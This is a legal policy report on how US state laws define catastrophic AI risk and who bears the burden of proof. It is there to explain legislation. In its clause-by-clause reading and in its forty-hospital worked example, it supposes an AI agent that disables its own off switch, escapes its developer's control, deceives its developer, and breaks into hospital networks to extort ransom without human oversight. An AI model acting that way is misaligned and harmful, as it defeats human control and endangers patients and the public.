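# How US states define catastrophic AI risk, why industry calls the criteria speculative and subjective, and who bears the burden of proof

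## What the dispute is about and the legal terms it uses

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws that place safety duties on the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The laws apply to *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They address *catastrophic risk*, the statutory term for a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to mass casualties or very large property damage. No AI model is known to have caused harm on that scale. Critics object that the laws regulate hypothetical harms and use terms too vague to apply. Supporters answer that states cannot wait for a disaster of this size before acting.

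Both complaints appear in the legislative record of California's SB 53. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper by staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee for a hearing that May, compares frontier models with automated decision systems, the narrower software that scores job applicants, tenants and criminal defendants. The older systems had a record of failure. Amazon had abandoned an automated hiring tool that excluded women, and hospitals had installed a sepsis predictor that missed two-thirds of cases. For catastrophic harm from frontier models, the staff could cite experiments but no cases of people being harmed. They called the risks "for the moment, speculative and remote", but added that the consequences might be catastrophic or even existential.

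The other complaint came in a joint letter from three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill from that September, reprints the letter. The groups objected to the "inherently subjective nature" of certain terms, specifically those that set the level of danger at which an employee who raises the alarm gains legal protection. The same letter called the risks from small developers' models "very real", so the groups were not denying that AI could do great harm.

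Calling the criteria "speculative" questions whether the harm is likely, while calling them "subjective" questions how the law is worded. The two objections need separate answers, because a law can address a well-evidenced harm and still be badly worded. Some criticism of the wording also came from outside industry. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's bill, she wrote that it lacked "adequate specificity" as drafted, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature.

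In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety law in the nation. It took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on 19 December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in Chicago on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

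Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call *preemption*, but Congress has not overridden any of these state laws. The main attempts at preemption so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of them is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast noted in late November 2026 in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*.

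### "Speculative risk" is a label, not a legal test

In this debate, a speculative risk is a harm that someone argues is possible but that nobody has observed at the scale claimed. Critics of the laws use the label to argue for restraint. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee used the same word in their September analysis of SB 53, writing that the "more speculative risks" create an "evidence dilemma". They took that phrase from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by nearly 100 experts. The dilemma is that early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave legislators acting only after a sudden jump in what the models can do.

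The word "speculative" has no legal force in SB 53 and appears nowhere in the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. The law's test is whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* opens with the same words, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls that definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. So none of the three states defines the risk by whether it is speculative.

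A risk can be speculative and still be foreseeable. Engineers can foresee that a dam with a cracked wall may burst, even if it has held for fifty years. To exclude a harm from the definition, a developer would have to argue that nobody could reasonably anticipate it or that the risk was too slight to count as material. That argument would be stronger if the harm had never happened, but this alone would not prove it.

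### From a possible harm to a legal duty

To turn a fear about AI into an obligation on a particular company, a law must specify, among other things, whom it covers and who can sue. The table summarizes these provisions in SB 53.

| What the law has to settle | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Which developers | Anyone who trains a frontier model; heavier duties for "large frontier developers", with annual revenue above $500 million |
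| How large a harm | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| By what route | Expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; escape from human control |
| What causal link | The developer's work on the model, or its use, will "materially contribute" to the harm |
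| How likely | "Foreseeable and material", with no percentage |
| What the developer must do | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on new models, report serious incidents, refrain from punishing employees who warn of danger |
| Who enforces it | The Attorney General, through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation; employees, through lawsuits over retaliation |

A company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Computing power and revenue trigger this duty, so it applies even if the company's own tests suggest that the model is harmless, and the state does not have to show otherwise. The rows on size, route, cause and likelihood determine what the framework must address.

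Much of SB 53 therefore applies whether or not anyone has shown that a catastrophe is likely. In its findings, the legislature expresses only a "concern" that advanced systems "could have" dangerous capabilities. An opponent can fairly call that a low bar for legislation. But the main duty is to write down a safety process, publish it and follow it, and a concern may be enough to justify a disclosure rule even if it would not justify a ban.

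In other parts of the law, the definition of catastrophic risk does decide whether a duty applies. A developer has 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk. An employee's protection against retaliation can also depend on whether the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a danger of this kind. The trade groups' complaint about subjectivity is strongest in these cases, because someone has to decide whether the facts fit the definition. Accounts and training records can show whether a company has crossed the revenue and computing thresholds, but deciding whether a risk is "material" takes judgment.

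SB 1047 would have attached far greater consequences to the same kind of definition. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summary, it would have barred developers from releasing a model if the risk was unreasonable or if the model could help bring about *critical harm*, the bill's term for the disasters it covered. A dispute over the definition would have decided whether a product could reach the market, whereas the equivalent dispute under SB 53 is usually about a report.

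Enforcement varies by state. California's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have some duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amended RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, but large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

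### The vocabulary of proof

Arguments about these laws use many courtroom terms, often loosely. The most common is *burden of proof*, which covers two separate duties.

The *burden of production* is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. For example, a tenant who claims to have paid the March rent has to bring a receipt, a bank statement or a witness. The *burden of persuasion* falls on the side that loses if the evidence leaves the decision-maker undecided. If the tenant has that burden and the receipt is as doubtful as the landlord's ledger, the tenant loses. When evidence is scarce, as it is for catastrophic AI risk, the outcome can depend entirely on which side has the burden of persuasion.

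The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker has to be. Most civil cases need only a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning more likely than not. *Clear and convincing evidence* is a stricter civil standard, and criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A neighbour can win the price of a broken window by showing that you probably threw the ball, but a prosecutor who charges you with vandalism has to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

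SB 53 uses the phrase "burden of proof" once, in its section on whistleblowers. An employee who sues must show by a preponderance of the evidence that conduct the section forbids contributed to the company's action against them, such as a dismissal or demotion. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 does not expressly assign either side the burden of proving that a catastrophe is likely or unlikely.

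*Reasonable care* means the precautions that a sensible person in the same position would take, such as putting out a warning sign after mopping a shop floor. Courts use it as the ordinary test of negligence. *Foreseeability* concerns what such a person would have anticipated. For example, a driver who parks on a steep hill without the handbrake can foresee that the car will roll, even if it never has before. SB 53 includes foreseeability in its definition of catastrophic risk but imposes no general duty of reasonable care. Its findings state only that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required reasonable measures to prevent critical harm.

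A *rebuttable presumption* is a conclusion that a court draws from a proven fact unless the other side disproves it. For example, a court presumes that a properly addressed and posted letter arrived unless the addressee shows that it did not. Legislators could favour developers by presuming that those who followed a recognised safety standard took reasonable care. They could also put the burden of proof on developers by presuming that a model is dangerous once it passes a certain test, unless its developer shows otherwise. SB 53 contains neither presumption, but it has a related provision for incident reports, under which a developer that meets a federal standard designated by the Office of Emergency Services counts as complying with California's reporting rules.

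### Justifying a law and proving a case

Much of the argument over who should bear the burden of proof runs together two burdens that fall on different people at different times.

The legislature has the burden of justifying a law before passing it, and this burden is mainly political. Legislators hold hearings, read conflicting testimony and vote, and no rule of evidence sets how probable a disaster must be. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked for regulation grounded in "empirical evidence and science", he was saying that the legislature had not yet met this burden to his satisfaction. Courts can review the justification afterwards, but for ordinary economic regulation they generally ask only whether the legislature had a rational basis for acting. They demand more when a law restricts a constitutional right such as free speech.

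A party's burden of proof arises later, in a case under the law. Suppose California's Attorney General sues a large developer for failing to publish a framework. As the plaintiff in a civil action, the Attorney General would ordinarily have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the developer failed to publish one. Because the duty to publish does not depend on proof of catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would not have to prove that the developer's model could have killed anyone, and the developer could not defend itself by showing that catastrophic risk is speculative.

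The slogans on both sides blur this distinction. "The state should prove the harm first" may mean that legislators should wait for better evidence, or that an attorney general should have to prove danger in court before a company owes any duty. "Developers should prove their models are safe" may be a general view about who should bear the risk when the evidence is uncertain, or a proposal for a licensing law that bars developers from selling a model until they satisfy an official that it is safe. A person can accept either slogan in one sense and reject it in the other. For example, someone can consistently think that thin evidence justifies a light disclosure law and that the state should have to prove every violation of it.

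The two phrases from the California record fall on different sides of this distinction. Committee staff called frontier risks "speculative and remote" when telling legislators what to weigh before voting. The trade groups' phrase "inherently subjective" was about applying the law afterwards, when an employee, a company and perhaps a judge would have to decide whether a particular danger was specific and substantial enough. Better evidence about AI could resolve the staff's doubt without resolving the trade groups' complaint, which depends on how the legislature words the law.

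## How state laws and bills define catastrophic AI risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence, which New York and Illinois have since adopted almost word for word. A risk qualifies only if it meets all the requirements for how likely the harm is, how large it is, how much the developer contributes to it and how the model causes it. The definition combines fixed numbers with words such as "material" and "meaningful", which none of the three laws defines.

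### SB 53's definition, clause by clause

SB 53's definition, which AGORA prints as enacted, starts with a "foreseeable and material risk". The surrounding section defines twelve terms, but not "foreseeable" or "material". A court would probably borrow the meaning of "foreseeable" from negligence law. "Material" usually means significant enough to matter to a decision, but it is hard to apply here because probability has to be weighed against severity. A 1-in-10 chance of killing 100 people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100,000 both equal ten expected deaths. The law has no rule for deciding whether both risks are material or only the more likely one.

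The definition also requires a risk that the company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, so the words "storage" and "use" extend the definition to models that the company has never released. Thieves might copy such a model from the company's servers, or the company's own engineers might lose control of it while using it internally.

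A model can contribute materially to a harm without being its only or main cause. Using a model to cut a weapon project from ten months to eight falls between supplying a bomb's detonator, which contributes materially to the explosion, and selling the bomber food, which does not.

Under the statute, the harm must be either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or property losses above $1 billion. A chemical release that kills nobody but leaves 51 people with lasting lung damage would therefore be large enough.

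Several summaries misstate this threshold. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) refers only to "more than 50 deaths", although the same staff analysis gives the correct wording later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also mentions only deaths, giving the figure as "50+". The Forum's *California's SB 53* includes serious injury but sets the figure at "50 or more", when the statute requires at least 51.

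That explainer also makes a more serious mistake by listing the ways a model can cause harm as alternatives to the harm threshold. The statute requires both that the model cause harm in one of the listed ways and that the harm reach the threshold. On the explainer's reading, any model that escaped its user's control would pose a catastrophic risk, even if it could do no damage.

The harm must also arise from "a single incident", so a developer does not add up small, separate losses. If a model helped thieves steal $2,000 from each of a million people, the losses would total $2 billion but might come from a million incidents. SB 53 does not define "incident". A court would be unlikely to apply the single-incident requirement only to property damage, even though the phrase directly follows those words. The list of routes is attached to the same phrase, so that very strict reading would count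 deaths by any route.

The first route is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this "a relatively high standard", and a model that only explained school chemistry would not meet it. The statute does not specify what level of expertise counts. A chemistry graduate and a career weapons scientist are both experts compared with a layperson, but they could offer very different help.

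The second route covers what a model does with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The comparison with a human is necessary because the law does not treat software as capable of committing a crime. But a killing is usually murder only if the killer had a certain state of mind, so someone would have to decide what state of mind to give the imagined human. The list of crimes is short and omits, for example, arson and kidnapping.

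The third route is "evading the control" of the developer or the user, which requires no crime. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) managing a chemical plant might disable its own off switch and then cause an explosion. This would meet the definition if the explosion was large enough.

### What the definition leaves out

SB 53 lists three exclusions beside the definition and puts a fourth near the end of the chapter.

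The first exclusion covers risks from information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. If a model repeats a recipe for toxic gas from a library book, the resulting risk does not count, on the reasoning that the model has added little. A model that combined fragments from fifty papers into one working procedure would be harder to classify, because only the fragments were public.

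SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had a similar exclusion, but only for information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get. SB 53 drops that condition, so a paper in a specialist journal may count as public even if few people could find or understand it. SB 53 is stricter about alternative sources. A developer cannot cite a competitor's smaller foundation model as one, whereas SB 1047 ruled out only the very large models it covered and their derivatives.

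The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. If the Air Force used a model to plan a lawful strike, the risk of deaths from that strike would not count. SB 53 has no such exclusion for state or foreign governments.

The third applies where a frontier model is combined with other software but does not materially contribute to the harm. For example, a hospital program might use a frontier model to write appointment reminders, while a separate part of the program miscalculates drug doses. The model would not have contributed to the patients' injuries. This provision mostly repeats the main definition's requirement of material contribution, but it clarifies how that requirement applies to companies whose models are used in other firms' products.

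The fourth is lost equity value, meaning a fall in what a company's shares are worth. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", so without this exclusion an investor could argue that a fallen share price is lost property. If hackers steal $200 million from a bank and its market value then drops by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts. New York's law contains the same exclusion, as does the engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, a version printed before the bill's final passage.

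### Which models and companies the laws cover

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, applies to the original training run and the developer's later training combined. For example, a company might use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 3 × 10^25 more to improve its reasoning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, even though neither figure does alone.

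A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used that much computing power on the model, or intends to. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and trains it for a few more days therefore appears to fall outside the definition.

The $500 million threshold for large frontier developers applies to the combined gross revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would qualify through its grocery sales. Money from investors is not revenue, so an AI laboratory that had raised $5 billion but had few customers would not qualify.

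SB 53's whistleblower section has its own version of the definition, which uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, even though the rest of the law covers only the largest.

New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities there for academic research.

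### The bills compared

The table includes two versions of the RAISE Act because the legislature passed one text in June 2025 and replaced it after the governor signed it. The earlier text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

| Law or bill | Status | Models covered | Harm covered | Link to the model or developer |
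|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs; some fine-tuned models | Mass casualties from a CBRN weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model under limited oversight; other harms as grave | Model "caused or materially enabled" the harm |
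| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident by one of three routes | Foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will "materially contribute" |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Signed December 2025, then replaced | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs; some smaller models trained from larger ones | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a CBRN weapon or a crime by a model acting alone | Developer's use, storage or release of the model "caused or materially enabled" the harm; stricter test if another person inflicted it |
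| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Not enacted; returned to committee, May 2026 | Over 10^26 operations or over $100 million in computing costs | "Critical harms" | No immunity if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly |

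Unlike the others, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* uses its definition to limit developers' liability. Under the bill, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The last recorded action, on 22 May 2026, sent the bill back to the Senate's Assignments committee.

In a bill like SB 3444, a broader definition helps developers because it would shield more companies, whereas a lower threshold under SB 53 imposes a duty on more of them. SB 3444's definition of a frontier model is broader because a model could qualify on either computing power or cost alone, while SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act generally required both.

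### How the drafting moved

An early version of SB 1047 centered on "hazardous capability", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes as a model's ability to enable certain disasters in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without the model. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably rule out that its model had such a capability or came close to having one.

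The final version of SB 1047 used "critical harm" as its central term, and the comparison with a world without the model remained mainly in the exclusion for public information. The bill did not define "mass casualties", and it included a catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. This left unclear whether twenty deaths would be enough and what kinds of disaster the catch-all covered.

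SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a number and has no catch-all, so a disaster outside its three routes does not count, however large. It therefore covers fewer AI-assisted attacks by human hackers. SB 1047 included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave "precise instructions", even if a person carried out the attack. Under SB 53, a cyberattack fits the second route only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

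Earlier drafts of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at 100, and the enacted law lowered it to 50, which widened the definition of catastrophic risk. Most of the late amendments narrowed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in an earlier analysis that a $100 million revenue threshold had been added to spare smaller start-ups. By September 2025, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million.

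The September amendments also merged the separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill. The enacted text no longer lists dangerous abilities separately. Helping with a weapon or escaping control matters as a way a model could cause harm of the required size. Developers must still describe their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they consider a model dangerous, but they choose those levels themselves.

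New York's legislature widened its definition by lowering the casualty figure from 100 or more to more than 50 and by adding loss of control as a way to meet it. It also narrowed the definition by adding the single-incident requirement and the exclusions, and by limiting the crimes covered to four. The earlier text had covered any state crime that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York also replaced its coverage test, which was based on training cost, with California's.

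The amendments also removed a strict causal test. Suppose a terrorist used a model's advice to make a nerve agent. Under the June 2025 text, the deaths would have been attributed to the developer only if its activities were a "substantial factor" in them, the terrorist's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and better design, security or safety measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum presents "probable consequence" as a general requirement of the bill, but the text applied it only when another person had inflicted the harm.

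### Which parts are numbers and which need judgement

SB 53 sets four thresholds: 10^26 computing operations, $500 million in revenue, 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. A company can check the computing and revenue figures against its own records, but nobody can check the casualty and damage figures until after a disaster. Most risk assessments take place before any disaster, so the company has to predict how many people a misused model might hurt, and two competent teams could reach very different answers.

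SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts each year with inflation. SB 53 doesn't adjust its $1 billion threshold, so the threshold would cover smaller disasters as prices rise. If prices rose by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $744 million buys today.

The other elements depend on judgement from the start, including whether a risk is foreseeable and material, whether a contribution is material, whether an injury is serious, whether help is expert-level and whether oversight is meaningful. The disputes will be about borderline cases, but some cases will be easy. For example, a sprained ankle is clearly not a serious injury in this context, and a person who approves every step an agent takes is clearly overseeing it.

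By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is harder to measure than the other three.

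### A worked example: forty hospitals

Suppose a user gives an agent built on a frontier model a bank account, tells it to make money, and leaves it running for nine days. The agent breaks into the networks of 40 hospitals, locks their patient records and demands a ransom. Nobody dies or is seriously injured, but the hospitals estimate their losses at $1.3 billion.

The attack fits SB 53's second route because it is both a cyberattack and extortion. The total looks large enough, but only damage to or loss of property counts. Ransom payments and ruined equipment should qualify. It is less clear that income lost from cancelled operations would, because the hospital never owned that money. If $400 million of the total was lost income and a court excluded it, the remaining $900 million would be below the threshold.

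The outcome could depend on whether the attacks count as a single incident. The average loss is $32.5 million per hospital, so if each break-in is a separate incident, none comes near $1 billion. A lawyer arguing for one incident would stress that one agent followed one instruction in one continuous campaign, while an opposing lawyer would point to 40 networks, 40 ransom demands and nine days. The case for a single incident would be much stronger if the agent had broken into one billing company and reached all 40 hospitals through it in the same hour. SB 1047 would have avoided most of this argument because it covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure.

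The agent clearly lacked meaningful oversight if the user really did walk away. The question is harder if the agent sent the user a summary every evening and the user could have stopped it but never opened the messages. If the user had read and approved each ransom demand, a court would probably find the oversight meaningful, and the attack would no longer fit the second route. It would not fit the third either, because the agent was under its user's control. The attack would then fall outside the definition, even though the hospitals would have suffered the same losses. SB 53 also does not specify whose oversight counts, and the developer's security staff might have been watching the agent's activity even if its user was not.

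If 45 patients died because doctors could not see their records, and property damage came to $900 million, most people would consider this worse than the first version. But neither figure exceeds the statute's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the statute offers no way to combine them, so the harm would not be large enough on these figures alone.

Serious injuries could change that, because they count towards the same total as deaths. If five other patients were seriously injured, the total would be 50, one short of the threshold. Whether the attack met it might then depend on whether a sixth patient's injury was serious, a word that SB 53 does not define.

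The other bills would treat the second version differently. Under SB 1047, the $900 million in damage would be enough by itself if the hospitals counted as critical infrastructure. Under the June 2025 RAISE Act, 45 deaths would count only if at least 55 more people had been seriously injured.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk rather than a catastrophic event, so these totals do not settle whether the model posed one. An agent that killed 45 people in 40 hospitals could plausibly have killed more than 50, and its developer would struggle to argue afterwards that this possibility was unforeseeable. The totals matter more for incident reports, because developers must report harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A developer could argue that this harm must itself pass one of the thresholds, and the state could reply that any harm from such a risk is enough. This dispute would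 not matter if the agent had escaped its user's control, because a loss of control that causes even one death is reportable on its own.

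## Who has to prove what under each law

State laws and bills on frontier AI define catastrophe in similar terms but differ widely in how much developers and the state each have to prove. Early drafts of SB 1047 put the heaviest burden on developers, who could avoid the main safety duties only by showing that their model was not dangerous. Montana's "right to compute" law puts the burden on government, which has to justify restrictions on the lawful use of computers. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it fall between the two.

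The differences matter most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. The table is ordered roughly from the heaviest burden on developers to the heaviest burden on government.

| Law or bill | What the developer must do | If nobody knows whether the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | Rule out hazardous capabilities or take on extra safety duties | The extra duties apply |
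| SB 1047, as passed | Take reasonable care; hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Release is lawful unless the state proves carelessness or unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Put safeguards in place; hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Much the same |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer's own framework governs |
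| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The same, but an auditor looks at the developer's work |
| Colorado's 2024 act (on discrimination) | Take reasonable care | A developer that met the act's requirements has a presumption in its favour |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and a report to gain immunity | Immunity will usually hold |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Test models and hire outside evaluators | The model stays available |
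| Montana's right-to-compute law | Nothing, in most cases | The government will struggle to justify a restriction |

### SB 1047: from ruling out danger to taking care

SB 1047 began with the positive safety determination. Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* quotes an early digest of the bill that uses the term. To make this determination under the April 2024 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer would have had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. That decision had to leave a margin for safety and allow for what other people might do to the model later, such as training it further or removing its safeguards.

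A developer cannot test a model before building it, so the bill let the developer make the determination by comparing the planned model with an older one that was plainly harmless or had already passed. The new model had to be expected to score lower on every relevant standard test and be no more capable in general. A company repeating last year's work on a smaller scale could use this route, but one trying to build the world's most capable model could not, and would normally have had to wait until it could test the finished model.

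The developer made the determination without any official's approval, but had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. An honest mistake did not count as a violation if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train and release its model, but it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol that named specific tests, and certify its compliance every year to a new state agency. The bill prohibited training or release only if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. Doubt about a model's abilities therefore counted against the developer by adding to its safety duties.

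The April text also made a determination unreasonable if it overlooked a foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, the federal AI Safety Institute or a similar body had identified it by the time of release. SB 53 has no such rule.

The standard then changed in stages. Later in April, the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A subsequent version of the bill replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability. In June, a legislative committee analysis proposed removing the exemption and requiring every covered developer to write a safety protocol that gave reasonable assurance against producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill the Legislature passed in August replaced this with a duty to take reasonable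 care.

Reasonable assurance concerns the result, while reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. A restaurant that chills its fish and cleans its knives has taken reasonable care even if a customer falls ill, but it may not have been able to assure customers that the fish was safe. Changing the standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care therefore made it easier to meet. Removing the exemption made compliance harder, because a developer could no longer avoid the duties by showing that its model was harmless.

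To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have looked at the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how thoroughly it had investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a company could have matched its rivals' precautions and still lost if all of them were careless.

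Under the final bill, the Attorney General would ordinarily have had the burden of proving that a developer had been careless or had released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But the bill required the developer to produce much of the evidence in advance. Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer also had to hire an auditor every year and send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance.

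The remedies also changed. Under the April draft, a court could fine a developer up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, even if no one had been harmed. The court could issue an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) or order the model deleted only if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The final bill reversed these conditions. The state could seek the main fine, now a percentage of the computing cost, only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat, but it could seek an injunction without either. A developer that had spent $150 million on computing could have faced a fine of up to $15 million for a first violation that injured someone. If the developer had released an unreasonably risky model that had not yet caused harm, the state's main remedy would have been a court order to withdraw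 it.

### New York's release ban and its removal

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 similarly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to write a safety protocol, keep records of their tests and put appropriate safeguards in place. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

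To win a penalty for breaking the ban, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, but not that anyone had been hurt. Courts usually judge whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of avoiding it. If a danger was unknown, the developer could not have been certain that a release was lawful, and the state would have had difficulty proving a violation.

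Ignorance would not always have protected the developer, though. The state could have argued that releasing a powerful model without proper tests was unreasonable, just as driving at night without headlights is unreasonable even if the road is empty. That argument would have been strong against a company that ran no tests but much weaker against one that tested carefully and got an unclear result.

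The March 2026 amendments removed the ban and adopted California's approach of requiring a published framework. They cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the amended act, a developer that follows its framework and reports truthfully does not violate the act by releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Someone injured by the model could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

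### SB 53: publishing a framework and keeping to it

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A large developer must describe in its framework its capability thresholds, what safeguards it adds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses the content, so it could apparently satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

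The developer must then follow its framework. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to an outside test for biological misuse before every release, then skips the test for one release. The Attorney General would need to prove only that the developer made the commitment and broke it.

This rule gives companies a reason to write vague promises. A framework that commits to "consulting outside experts where appropriate" would be much harder to enforce than one that names a test and a deadline. A developer can also change its framework, including by raising a danger threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a justification.

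By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

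SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A late amendment added an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a company honestly reported that its model could not help with a nerve agent, and a later test showed that it could, the exception would protect the company if it had run a careful series of tests. It might not protect a company that had tested for only one afternoon, because the company's belief could be sincere but unreasonable.

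The law does not specify who must prove that the exception applies. A court might treat it as a defence for the developer to establish, or require the Attorney General to prove that the statement was dishonest or unreasonable. This could decide a close case, because most of the evidence about what a company knew would be in its own files.

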